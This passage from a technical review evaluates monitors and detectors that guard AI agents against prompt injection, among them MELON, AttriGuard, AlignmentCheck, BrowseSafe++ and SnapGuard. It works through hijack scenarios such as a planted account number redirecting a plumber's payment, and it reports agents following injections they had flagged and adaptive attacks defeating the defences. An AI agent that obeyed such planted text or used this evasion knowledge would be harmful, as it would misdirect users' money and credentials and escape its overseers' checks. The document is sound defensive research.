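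Meta also used AgentDojo, whose 97 simulated tasks include banking, travel and office work. It ran AlignmentCheck on recorded sessions from ten models, all with the same type of attack. The last column shows results with PromptGuard 2 added, a small classifier that looks for attacks in the text the agent receives.

| | No monitor | AlignmentCheck | AlignmentCheck and PromptGuard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
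| Attacks that succeeded | 17.6% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Honest tasks completed | 47.7% | 43.1% | 42.7% |

The fall from 47.7 to 43.1 percent implies a fairly high rate of false alarms. Meta counted a false alarm only if it interrupted an otherwise successful session, so AlignmentCheck stopped about 10 percent of these sessions (4.6 of every 47.7), roughly four times the false positive rate in Meta's own test.

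The figures for attacks may also be too favourable. Meta counted an attack as prevented if the judge raised an alert at any point in the session, but an alert raised after a payment has gone through is too late to stop it.

In one published session, the judge took 0.9 seconds to assess the first action and 1.5 seconds to assess the second. Meta describes AlignmentCheck as experimental and recommends full checks mainly for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions. These results all come from Meta, but outside researchers have since tested the tool.

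### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's critic may have even less information, because it receives only metadata about each proposed action. Parker doesn't say what the metadata include, so we don't know whether the critic receives the agent's reasons or the text the agent is about to type.

When the critic vetoes an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which revises its plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Retrying helps when the agent has made an ordinary mistake. In a hijack, however, the planner may still be reading the planted text, so it may propose the same action in a different form, which gives the critic another chance to approve it by mistake.

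Google gives no error rates for the critic in either of two posts about it. Parker says that Google runs automated attacks against Chrome's agent and uses their success rate to assess engineering changes, but he doesn't give the rate. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, writes that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but also gives no figure. Outsiders can't estimate from these posts how many hijacks the critic stops or how many legitimate actions it vetoes. Besides using the critic, Chrome restricts which sites the agent can use and asks the user to confirm sensitive actions.

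### How much should the judge see?

Showing the judge the page gives it facts it may need, but also makes it easier to mislead, because an attacker may have written some of the page.

The judge can detect hijack A without seeing the page. It might reasonably allow step 3, where the agent opens other messages, because the agent could be looking for the invoice. But step 5 plainly goes beyond the request, whatever the plumber's email contains.

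The same judge may also stop a legitimate payment. Suppose the plumber's invoice asks customers to pay through a billing site. The agent then has to open an unfamiliar site and fill in a form. The invoice explains why, but neither AlignmentCheck nor the critic receives it. The agent's stated reason, which AlignmentCheck does receive, might mention the billing site, but a hijacked agent could give the same reason.

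In hijack B, AlignmentCheck would probably allow the payment, because it accepts actions related to the user's request. The agent's reasoning could still reveal the attack, since Chennabasappa and colleagues observe that agents often state explicitly that they are following a website's instructions. But if the reasoning contains no such statement, there is no basis for flagging the payment.

A judge that read the email would find two account numbers, one in the invoice and one in the planted text. It could then stop the payment or ask the user. But the planted text has already misled the agent into using the wrong number, and it could mislead the judge too, particularly if both use the same underlying model.

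Withholding the page doesn't fully protect the judge either, because planted text can reach it through the agent. The agent may repeat an instruction in its reasoning, or copy it into a form along with the rest of the user's mail. Meta suggests first scanning the judge's input for known attacks. Agent-Sentry shows its judge only a short excerpt of the text that supplied a detail. This gives the judge some of the evidence it needs on hijack B while limiting how much untrusted text it reads.

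### MELON: replacing the request

A monitor can also test the agent by changing part of its input, repeating the current step and checking whether the agent still chooses the same action.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, change the request. An agent that is working for its user should act differently when the request changes. A hijacked agent should carry on as before, because it is following the page. Before the agent carries out an action, MELON takes four steps:

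1. It replaces the user's request with a neutral one, which is to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it.
2. It gives the agent's model this request and everything the agent has read so far, but leaves out the agent's earlier actions.
3. It adds any tool calls the model proposes to a list, without carrying them out.
4. It compares the agent's real proposal with every call on the list and stops the session if any of them is similar enough.

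To measure similarity, MELON describes each call in a line of text and converts the line into a list of numbers, *a* or *b*:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, and MELON raises an alarm if the result is above 0.8. For payments, MELON compares only the recipient and the amount. For emails, it compares only the recipients, so an attacker's email still matches if its wording differs between the two runs.

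MELON keeps the calls from earlier steps because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's, while the masked run may start the attacker's task immediately. It raises an alarm only when a call in the real run matches one in the masked run. If it raised an alarm for every call in the masked run, it would stop sessions in which the real agent had read a planted instruction and ignored it.

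Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with four types of attack. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks agents completed when there was no attack.

| Model | Attacks: no monitor | Attacks: MELON | Honest tasks: no monitor | Honest tasks: MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 0.2% | 80.4% | 68.0% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% | 1.0% | 57.7% | 50.5% |
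| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 1.3% | 74.9% | 63.9% |

MELON stopped almost all the attacks, but it also ended the user's task. Under the most effective attack on GPT-4o, the share of user tasks completed fell from 54 percent to 33 percent.

With GPT-4o, MELON wrongly stopped 9 of the 97 honest sessions, a false positive rate of 9.3 percent. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine were real security risks, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source without checking them. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the bill contains an instruction to transfer money to a particular account. The masked run proposes the transfer because of that instruction, and the real agent proposes it because the user wants the bill paid. This is almost exactly the honest plumber session. The transfer may be risky, but stopping it is a false alarm because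 the user wanted the payment made.

MELON also misses some attacks. In 48 of the 66 misses examined, the attacker wanted the agent to tell the user something, such as advice to buy an expensive product. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't detect this. In another 10, the real agent already had information that the masked run tried to fetch again, so the calls didn't match. In the remaining eight, the agent invented information or called a tool that didn't exist.

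The paper's title describes MELON as "provable". This refers to a version that repeats the masked run with *n* different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. The chance of a false alarm is then at most:

e^(−2n(θ − μ)²)

Here θ is the alarm threshold and μ is the expected similarity for honest actions. If n is 100, θ is 0.5 and μ is 0.3, the limit is e^(−8), or about 0.03 percent (the paper gives 0.018 percent). The formula assumes the runs make independent errors, but they all use the same model and read the same page. It also requires μ to be below θ. When a user asks the agent to pay a bill, the similarity is likely to be high with any of the neutral requests, so extra runs would make a false alarm more likely.

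### AttriGuard: weakening the page

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's request the same and changes what the agent read. This tests whether the agent would still take an action if the page could provide facts but not instructions.

AttriGuard repeats the current step with the same request and earlier actions, but with observations that a language model has rewritten. The model turns commands into descriptions and code-like data into ordinary sentences. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text mentions sending a report. The rewriting is meant to keep names, numbers and dates the same. A stricter setting also removes the reasons a text gives for doing something.

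AttriGuard then compares the agent's proposed call with the calls in the replay:

- If the replay doesn't use the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.
- If the replay contains an identical call, AttriGuard allows it.
- If the tool is the same but the details differ, a judging model decides. It sees the request, the proposed call and the replayed calls, but not the page.

After a block, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and can continue with the user's task.

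An agent that always acts on the rewritten text may miss details it needs, because rewriting can remove or blur them. When He and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 62 percent of honest tasks, compared with 71 percent when they used the rewritten text only for checking. Weaker rewriting raised completion to 76 percent but let 12 percent of attacks succeed.

The table lists predictions of how the two monitors would treat the plumber sessions, assuming the invoice asks for payment. Nobody has run either monitor on these sessions.

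| Session | MELON | AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The masked run also pays account 4471, so MELON raises a false alarm | The replay also pays account 4471, so the payment goes ahead |
| Hijack A | The masked run also sends the mail, so MELON stops the session | The replay leaves the mail alone, so AttriGuard blocks the action |
| Hijack B | The masked run also pays account 9038, so MELON stops the session | The outcome depends on which account the replay pays |

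MELON stops both hijack B and the honest payment, for the same reason. AttriGuard has some chance of telling them apart because the rewritten email still contains both account numbers. If the replay pays account 4471, the judging model should notice the different recipient and block the hijacked payment. If the replay pays 9038, the hijacked payment goes through. If an attacker forged the entire invoice, the replay would have only the attacker's account number to work from.

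He and colleagues don't claim to solve this last case. They exclude tasks in which the user lets outside content fully determine the detail the attacker wants to control. A request to pay whatever account an email gives is very close to such a task.

### AttriGuard's results and the cost of a second run

On AgentDojo, four types of attack succeeded in an average of 16.9 percent of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5 percent with Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, none succeeded. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 60 to 54 percent with Llama but rose from 58 to 67 percent with Gemini. There is no obvious reason for a security check to make an agent more capable, so part of the rise may come from chance or from an instruction that AttriGuard adds to the agent's input.

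Before the test, the researchers excluded four user tasks and 62 of the 944 attack cases as out of scope, including those in which the user lets outside content determine the action. MELON's false alarms came from tasks of this kind, so AttriGuard's perfect score doesn't show how it would handle the plumber's invoice.

AttriGuard did less well on Agent Security Bench, the collection Dang used to test Praetor. With GPT-4.1-mini, it reduced the average attack success rate from 88 to 40 percent. According to He and colleagues, many of the remaining attacks succeed because the user's own request calls for the sensitive action, and AttriGuard treats that request as trusted. They don't report how many attacks fit this description.

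They also tested MELON. With Gemini, 0.3 percent of attacks got past it, but with Llama 10.5 percent did. MELON's own paper reported 1.3 percent for the same Llama model. The two teams used different sets of attacks, so MELON's protection may depend heavily on the type of attack. Attackers who know how a monitor works can defeat it more often than these fixed attacks do, and in He and colleagues' tests this affected MELON much more than AttriGuard.

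The average time per task, measured under attack, shows what the second run costs.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 11.5 seconds | 14.2 seconds |
| MELON | 16.6 seconds | 29.5 seconds |
| AttriGuard | 32.4 seconds | 41.2 seconds |

Both monitors roughly double the calls to the agent's model. MELON can make the extra call at the same time as the original one, which saves time but not money. AttriGuard also has to rewrite each new observation before it can start the replay. For a browser agent, each click would require another run. An operator could avoid much of this cost by checking only actions with lasting effects, such as payments and messages. Meta is exploring a similar approach for AlignmentCheck.

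As with Praetor, tests on named tools such as "send money" don't show how well the method would work on clicks. Zhu and colleagues considered a test with web agents but left it out because its image-based attacks succeeded only about 1 percent of the time.

### Long tasks and plausible detours

Long tasks are more prone to false alarms because each action is tested separately, and any test can wrongly flag a legitimate action. AgentDojo's travel tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and AttriGuard reduced Llama's completion rate on the benign ones by roughly 20 percent.

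Even a low error rate adds up over a session. At *AgentTracer*'s false positive rate of 3.5 percent for single steps, a monitor whose errors were independent would raise at least one false alarm in 51 percent of honest sessions with 20 steps:

1 − (1 − 0.035)²⁰ ≈ 0.51

*AgentTracer* is less vulnerable because one wrongly marked step is not enough for it to report an injection, but a monitor that blocks each suspicious action separately has no such safeguard. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm flagged actions instead of blocking them, but on long tasks this could bring back the approval fatigue that a second model is supposed to prevent.

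A different problem arises when the attacker's goal could pass for part of the user's task. He et al. examined every AgentDojo attack that got past AttriGuard in their tests against adaptive attackers, and all of them aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. An agent might visit a site for more information anyway, so it still chose to do so after AttriGuard had weakened the page's influence.

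In one of Meta's published sessions, AlignmentCheck flagged an agent for visiting the same website. The user had asked for feedback on two named sites, so a visit to a third was clearly outside the task. If the user had asked the agent to research a topic, the same visit would have looked normal. Even a visit that does no harm in itself can expose the agent to more planted text, as in the WhatsApp attack on Atlas.

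## Is it easier to find the planted instruction than the hijacked action?

A judge that checks the agent's actions can miss a harmful step that looks like part of the task. The alternative is to screen what the agent reads for planted instructions, as Chrome's page classifier does. This could catch hijack B, whose actions all fit the user's request.

Finding the planted text is often easier than recognising the hijacked action, as long as the text reads as an instruction. However, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) treats the presence of an injection and the success of an attack as separate events. A detector trained to find injections may respond to their wording without showing whether they control the model.

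### What each approach can observe

A content detector can work before the agent acts, so it can keep the planted text from reaching the agent. But its alert doesn't indicate whether the agent would obey the text. An action monitor can't check anything until the agent proposes a step, but it can then examine the details the agent entered.

A page can also do harm without containing anything that reads as an instruction to an AI. A forged invoice, for example, lists the attacker's account number among the other billing details. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception fraudsters use on people. The page may look ordinary, but the action it leads to, such as typing a password into an unfamiliar site, is easier to recognise as harmful.

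### BrowseSafe++: the same page with and without an injection

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains a planted instruction. A detector therefore can't succeed by exploiting differences in general vocabulary, as it could in AgentDrift.

Some of the researchers work at Perplexity, and 32,187 of the injections come from live websites that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The team kept each injection unchanged and rewrote the surrounding page to protect privacy.

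Browser agents differ in what they receive, so each page comes in four views: the page's code (HTML), a simplified text version (Markdown), the accessibility tree (the outline of a page that browsers give to screen readers) and a screenshot.

The researchers trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of the pairs. Training reduces this quantity for each pair:

loss = ½ × (error on attacked page + error on clean page) + 0.75 × softplus(0.5 − attacked score + clean score)

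Softplus is a smooth function that is close to 0 for large negative numbers and rises with positive ones. The last term therefore penalises the detector unless the attacked page scores clearly higher than its clean twin. In use, the detector reads a page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens and gives the page the highest score of any window.

The researchers compared it with 16 other models, most of them general-purpose models given written instructions for spotting injections. None of the detectors received the user's request. The table shows some of the results for HTML, on 9,175 attacked pages and as many clean ones. Recall is calculated from the reported accuracy and false positive rate, and is approximate for Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused some pages.

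| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 0.983 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 0.916 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 0.865 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 0.739 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 found as many injections as the trained detector, but only by flagging two thirds of the clean pages. Web pages contain many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text, so a detector has to distinguish instructions meant for visitors from those meant to divert an agent.

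BrowseSafe-Guard did less well on the other views, with false positive rates of 7.4 percent on Markdown, 5.8 percent on accessibility trees and 6.1 percent on screenshots, and an F1 of about 0.93 on each. Different views also exposed different attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model, found 74 percent of the injections in its best text view and 88 percent when an alert in any of the three text views counted. Counting alerts this way would also combine the false alarms from all three views.

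These scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. An existing classifier and a list of 25 search patterns selected the candidate pages, and three language models then voted on which ones contained a real injection. The test therefore excludes attacks that all these tools miss. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a 2026 study of the public web, also relies on known patterns and so presents its counts as a lower bound.

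BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage over the general-purpose models because it had trained on the same collection. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested fifteen detectors on the text that agents' tools return, and its results were the opposite of what standard collections would suggest. A detector's success depended on whether it had trained on inputs of the same form, not on whether it had seen the same attack text.

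The pages in BrowseSafe++ cover dozens of languages, but 89 percent of the injections include English. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because an English injection is on a page in another language. The collection is therefore better for testing detection of English injections on non-English pages than detection of injections in other languages.

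Each injection from a live site has a date, so researchers can test a detector on attacks that appeared after its training data ends. Such tests are needed because new combinations of attack type, position on the page and attacker's goal keep appearing. The collection contained 481 combinations by the end of 2025, and another 133 appeared in the first nine months of 2026.

### Most of the injections did nothing

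Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks from the collection. With the injections exactly as found on the web, attacks succeeded in 0.5 to 4 percent of tasks, depending on the agent. An alert on one of these pages would correctly report an injection, but in at least 96 percent of cases the attack would have failed.

In another test, fifteen models carried out tasks on attacked pages and separately classified the same pages. The models followed the planted instruction in 11,035 cases, and in 74 percent of these the same model had flagged the page when asked to look for attacks. "Followed" is defined broadly, to include any movement towards the attacker's instruction. Even so, the result is a good argument for a separate detector, because a model that can recognise an injection may still follow it while working on a task.

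The researchers then placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead and carried on. The detector blocked 94.5 percent of the pages with the original injections.

| Out of 1,024 tasks | No detector | BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, on attacked pages | 41 | 14 |
| Completed tasks, on clean pages | 1,002 | 934 |

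The detector prevented 27 successful attacks when every task involved an injection, but when none did, it stopped the agent from completing 68 tasks it would otherwise have completed. Most of the pages it correctly blocked would have done no harm, because the agent would have ignored the injection.

### WebAgentGuard: reading the request as well

BrowseSafe-Guard checks a page without any information about why the agent opened it. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that receives the user's request, a screenshot and the page's text. The guard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. If it finds an injection, the system asks the user whether to continue, and ends the task if the user refuses.

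The guard runs while the agent chooses its next action. The larger of its two versions takes 3.2 seconds, and the agents in the test took 5.4 to 7.7 seconds per action, so the check usually adds no delay.

The researchers trained it on pages that GPT-5 wrote on 164 topics. On 1,000 more pages of this kind, half of which contained attacks, the larger version had a recall of 98.4 percent and raised no false alarms. On copies of popular websites with a different type of attack, recall fell to 90.2 percent and precision to 91.3 percent. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 8 percent.

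The guard reduced attacks on two working agents almost to zero, although both used models that are now old. It also slightly lowered the share of legitimate tasks the agents completed, mainly in shopping, where one interruption can spoil a long series of steps. The agents recovered part of this loss when the user could give a flagged page one-time approval.

Access to the user's request can also mislead the guard. In one published example, the guard missed a planted instruction when the user wanted cheap glasses and the page offered a program for finding low prices. The guard's reasoning treated the offer as support for the user's request, and the guard classified the page as safe.

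### SnapGuard: reading only the picture

Some agents work only from screenshots, so many text detectors cannot protect them without first extracting the words from the image. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that makes two checks and uses neither the request nor the page's code.

The first measures how varied the image is. At each pixel, SnapGuard calculates *g*, the size of the change in brightness, and then the variance of *g* over the whole screenshot:

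φ = average of g² − (average of g)²

A busy page with text and photographs has a high φ. Du and colleagues observed that attacked images tend to be smoother, so SnapGuard treats a φ below 4,450 as suspicious. The second check extracts the image's text twice, once normally and once with the palest areas inverted to bring out faint words, and searches it for phrases that request an action, such as opening a link or entering a password.

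The test used 2,185 malicious images from eight kinds of attack and 948 harmless ones.

| | SnapGuard | GPT-4o with detection instructions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Average recall | 66% | 55% |
| Average false positive rate | 9% | 0% |
| Time per image | 1.81 seconds | 14.50 seconds |

SnapGuard is much faster than GPT-4o and has a slightly higher F1, but it raised false alarms that GPT-4o did not. Its false positive rate was 14 percent on harmless screenshots, as opposed to separate images. As with checks on single actions, these errors would add up over a session. Its recall ranged from 13 to 82 percent across the eight attacks. Smoothness is only indirect evidence of an attack, because a plain login page is smooth too.

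### Prompt, content and action compared

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences at three levels against the same attacks. Prompt-level defences add warnings or examples to the agent's own instructions. Content detectors check the page, and an action guard checks each proposed step against the user's task.

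The attack pages imitate ten real websites. Each shows what looks like an ordinary notice, without openly stating a harmful goal, and the harm comes from where a click leads. A run counts as a compromise if, before any alarm is raised, the agent types into the attacker's sign-in page, grants the attacker a permission or requests a file from the attacker.

The content detectors include SnapGuard and *WARD* (2026). Like WebAgentGuard, WARD receives the request, a screenshot and the page's content. The action guard, DeAction, reads the task, a summary of earlier steps, the current screenshot and the proposed action. The table shows the share of 540 runs on fixed attack pages that ended in compromise.

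| Level | Defence | Agent with screenshot and page elements | Agent with screenshot only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| Prompt | Three sets of warnings | 89.4–93.7% | 96.5–98.7% |
| Prompt | Examples of cautious reasoning | 90.9% | 36.9% |
| Content | WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| Content | SnapGuard | 15.9% | 24.3% |
| Content | Simpler detectors | 89.3% | 92.0% |
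| Action | DeAction | 70.4% | 60.9% |

The warnings didn't help, and the simpler detectors never raised an alarm. SnapGuard has by far the best figures, but nearly all its alarms came from the smoothness check. Plain borders in one agent's screenshots helped trigger that check, so its results may not carry over to other browsers.

On an older set of pages where the attacker states the goal openly, WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced compromises of the first agent from 35.1 percent to zero. But WARD stopped almost no attacks when the page contained no overt instruction.

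To measure how often the defenses disrupt honest tasks, the researchers ran each agent 60 times on clean pages and pages with an ordinary cookie banner. The content detectors raised no alarms. DeAction interrupted 43 of the 60 runs (72 percent) with the first agent, while preventing only about a fifth of that agent's compromises. It interrupted 5 of 60 runs with the second agent. The researchers had replaced DeAction's original model with a small one, so the published system might do better. The content detectors' lack of alarms is also limited evidence, since the runs covered only 20 different pages.

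Retraining WARD on the new attack pages cut compromises to zero for both agents. But on harmless notices of the same kind, its false positive rate rose from 1.1 percent to 76.7 percent for the first agent and 38.9 percent for the second. The retrained detector had largely learned to flag notices, whether or not they were malicious.

When attackers adapted to each defence, the average share of runs that ended in compromise rose to about 92 percent for both agents.

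### Keeping the alert with the action log

Pinjari and Saint-Germain regard live defences and log analysis as complementary. An investigator with both a content alert and an action log can draw conclusions that neither supports alone.

| Content alert? | Actions | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Depart from the task | A hijack, with the flagged text as its probable source |
| Yes | Fit the task | An ignored injection, a false alarm or a hijack like B |
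| No | Depart from the task | The agent's own mistake, a missed injection or a page without an overt instruction |
| No | Fit the task | An honest session, or a hijack that left no sign in either record |

The combination helps most in the second row. Suppose a detector flags the passage in the plumber's email that contains account 9038. If the agent then types 4471, it ignored the passage, and the alert needs no urgent response. If it types 9038, the payment matches the flagged text, which is a good reason to hold the payment and telephone the plumber. The call is necessary because the two would also match if the plumber really had changed banks and the detector had flagged the announcement by mistake.

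This comparison is possible only if the log keeps the flagged passage and the time of the alert, since a "yes" alone doesn't show which part of the email caused it. BrowseSafe-Guard scores a page window by window, so an operator could save the highest-scoring window. With the passage saved, the operator can also search other sessions for the same text and check what those agents did after reading it.

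## How many alerts would be right in real use?

Investigators who compare alerts with action logs have to check the false alerts as well as the correct ones, and they will stop checking if nearly all the alerts are false. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the monitor's recall, its false positive rate and the base rate of hijacks. Nobody knows the base rate in real use, but we can calculate precision for any base rate we assume.

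### From recall to precision

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 sessions, of which 20 are hijacked. It has a recall of 0.771 and a false positive rate of 0.192, which Abbasi and colleagues measured for one of their detectors.

correct alerts = 20 × 0.771 ≈ 15

false alerts = 980 × 0.192 ≈ 188

Someone therefore has to read 203 alerts to find 15 hijacks, a precision of 7.6 percent. The other five hijacks raise no alert. In general, for a base rate *b*:

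precision = (b × recall) ÷ (b × recall + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

The top line is the share of all sessions that are hijacked and raise an alert. The bottom line adds the legitimate sessions that raise one. The same formula in terms of odds shows how much an alert tells us:

odds that an alert is correct = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

For this monitor, recall divided by the false positive rate is about 4, so an alert multiplies the odds of a hijack by about four. If 20 in 1,000 sessions are hijacked, the odds are 1 to 49 before an alert and about 4 to 49 after it, so a hijack is still unlikely.

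The table applies the same monitor to different base rates.

| Hijacks per 1,000 sessions | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 386 | 96 | 80% |
| 100 | 77 | 173 | 31% |
| 20 | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 8 | 190 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 192 | 0.4% |

If one session in 1,000 were hijacked, this monitor would raise about 250 false alerts for every correct one. It would still look fairly reliable in a test where half the sessions were hijacked.

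### The false positive rate that rare hijacks require

Half the alerts are correct when the monitor flags as many hijacked sessions as legitimate ones. At one hijack per 1,000 sessions and a recall of 0.771, this means:

0.001 × 0.771 = 0.999 × false positive rate

false positive rate ≈ 0.00077

For half of its alerts to be right, the monitor could raise a false alert in only one of about 1,300 legitimate sessions. Its actual false positive rate, 0.192, is roughly 250 times higher. If it caught every hijack at that same rate, its precision would rise only from 0.4 to 0.5 percent.

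Axelsson made this argument about break-ins on computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). His hypothetical office network produces 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both but also flagged one in 1,000 harmless events would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. If a detector flagged only one in 100,000 harmless events, 58 percent of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught just 70 percent of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

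The fallacy in the title is ignoring the base rate when judging such figures by intuition. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of having it.

One correct alert in two is a modest target. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would no longer trust an alarm that was wrong half the time.

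The base rate also depends on whether the monitor classifies whole sessions or individual steps. In AgentDrift, the collection of synthetic logs, 44 percent of sessions are hijacked, but Pinjari and Saint-Germain label only 17 percent of steps as hijacked. A monitor that classifies steps therefore needs a lower false positive rate to reach the same precision as one that classifies sessions.

Detectors that look for planted text have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates that one such detector would have a precision of 89 percent if one text in ten contained an injection, 43 percent at one in 100 and 7 percent at one in 1,000. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports each detector's recall at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Even that rate is high when attacks are rare. If one text in 1,000 contained an injection, a detector with that false positive rate would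 be right in about 9 percent of its alerts, even if it caught every injection.

### Eleven evaluations with plenty of attacks

Abbasi and colleagues examined how researchers had tested monitors that read agents' actions. They searched up to September 2026 and found eleven evaluations, including those of DriftNet, TraceAegis, Praetor, Agent-Sentry, Trajectory Guard, Skynet, TrajAD and LlamaFirewall. They didn't follow a formal search protocol, so they may have missed some.

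In the test sets that mixed normal sessions with attacks or other anomalies, 16 to 86 percent of sessions were abnormal. None of the eleven evaluations varied this share to measure the effect on precision. Six did not test on data from a second collection or source. The other five did so only partly. For example, some used outside attacks but no outside legitimate sessions.

It makes sense to put many attacks in a test, because with two hijacks in every 1,000 sessions, researchers would need 50,000 sessions to include 100 hijacks. They can still measure recall and the false positive rate on a balanced test, then use the formula to calculate precision at a realistic base rate. But the precision and F1 measured on the balanced test are not reliable forecasts for real use.

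The table applies this conversion to the published results of some of the monitors already described. The last two columns are calculations that assume each monitor's error rates would stay the same in real use.

| Monitor and test | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 20 hijacks per 1,000 | Precision at 1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftNet, AgentDrift | 98.5% | 1.5% | 58% | 6% |
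| AlignmentCheck, Meta's own test | 83% | 2.5% | 40% | 3% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 96% | 3.3% | 37% | 3% |
| Agent-Sentry, familiar collection | 96.8% | 3.6% | 35% | 3% |
| Agent-Sentry, older collections | 90.9% | 35.6% | 5% | 0.3% |

If one in 1,000 sessions were hijacked, at least nine in ten alerts from each monitor in the table would be false. Error rates may also change with the task. The two rows for Agent-Sentry show that its false positive rate rose tenfold on unfamiliar tasks. A forecast therefore needs a realistic hijack rate and error rates measured on sessions like those in real use.

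### The detectors and the two collections

Abbasi and colleagues measured both effects by running the same six detectors under different conditions. Five needed training, and the sixth was AlignmentCheck, Meta's tool that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request.

| Detector | What it reads |
|---|---|
| Behaviour detector | Ten general measurements, such as the number of steps and the length of the results |
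| Tool-count detector | The same measurements, and how often the agent called each tool |
| Sequence network | The same measurements, and the names of the tools in order |
| Rebuilt DriftNet | The tool names, details and results of every step |
| Word counter | The full text of the session, ignoring the order of steps |
| AlignmentCheck | The request, tool names and details, but no results |

The researchers ran AlignmentCheck with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. AlignmentCheck flags a session if the model flags any step in it.

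The researchers used two collections of sessions. A language model wrote the AgentDrift sessions, while those from AgentDojo, the set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, are recordings of agents calling the tools. The researchers selected 2,294 AgentDojo sessions in which an attack achieved its goal and 392 without an attack. They kept another 4,987, in which the attack failed, for separate tests.

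The threshold for each trained detector was set without looking at the test data, at the level that flagged 80 percent of the hijacked training sessions. Choosing a threshold after seeing the test results makes a detector look better than it would be in use. *Passing the Test You Trained On* chose its 1 percent threshold on the same harmless texts it used for testing, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

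### Results at a 2 percent base rate

The table shows the results on AgentDrift, with precision calculated for 20 hijacks per 1,000 sessions.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour detector | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
| Tool-count detector | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
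| Word counter | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

The tool-count detector has an AUROC of 0.879, but more than nine in ten of its alerts would be false because there are 49 legitimate sessions for every hijacked one.

The sequence network is much more usable than the tool-count detector. It catches fewer hijacks but raises about a quarter as many false alerts, so its precision is three times as high. A company that processed 10,000 sessions a day would get about 580 alerts a day instead of 2,030.

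A different threshold would change these figures, so Abbasi and colleagues also calculated an average precision over all thresholds:

average precision = sum of (increase in recall × precision) at each successive threshold

At a 2 percent base rate, the tool-count detector scored 0.23 and the sequence network 0.38. Random guessing would score about 0.02. Both detectors therefore do better than guessing, but neither would give mostly correct alerts across the range of thresholds.

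The word counter raised no false alerts in 825 legitimate sessions. Given that sample size, its true precision could be as low as 77 percent, which would still be excellent. The rebuilt DriftNet did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.998 and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. But both detectors read the text of the sessions, and tests on other data show that their scores are a poor guide to how well they detect hijacks in general.

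### The mix of legitimate sessions

A false positive rate is an average over the legitimate sessions the testers chose. The tool-count detector flagged 11.8 percent of AgentDrift's ordinary sessions but 38.7 percent of its hard negatives, which are legitimate sessions with suspicious content. The detector's precision at a 2 percent base rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of these two kinds of session.

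| Legitimate sessions in the test | Precision |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.7% |
| 73% ordinary, 27% hard negatives | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 3.9% |

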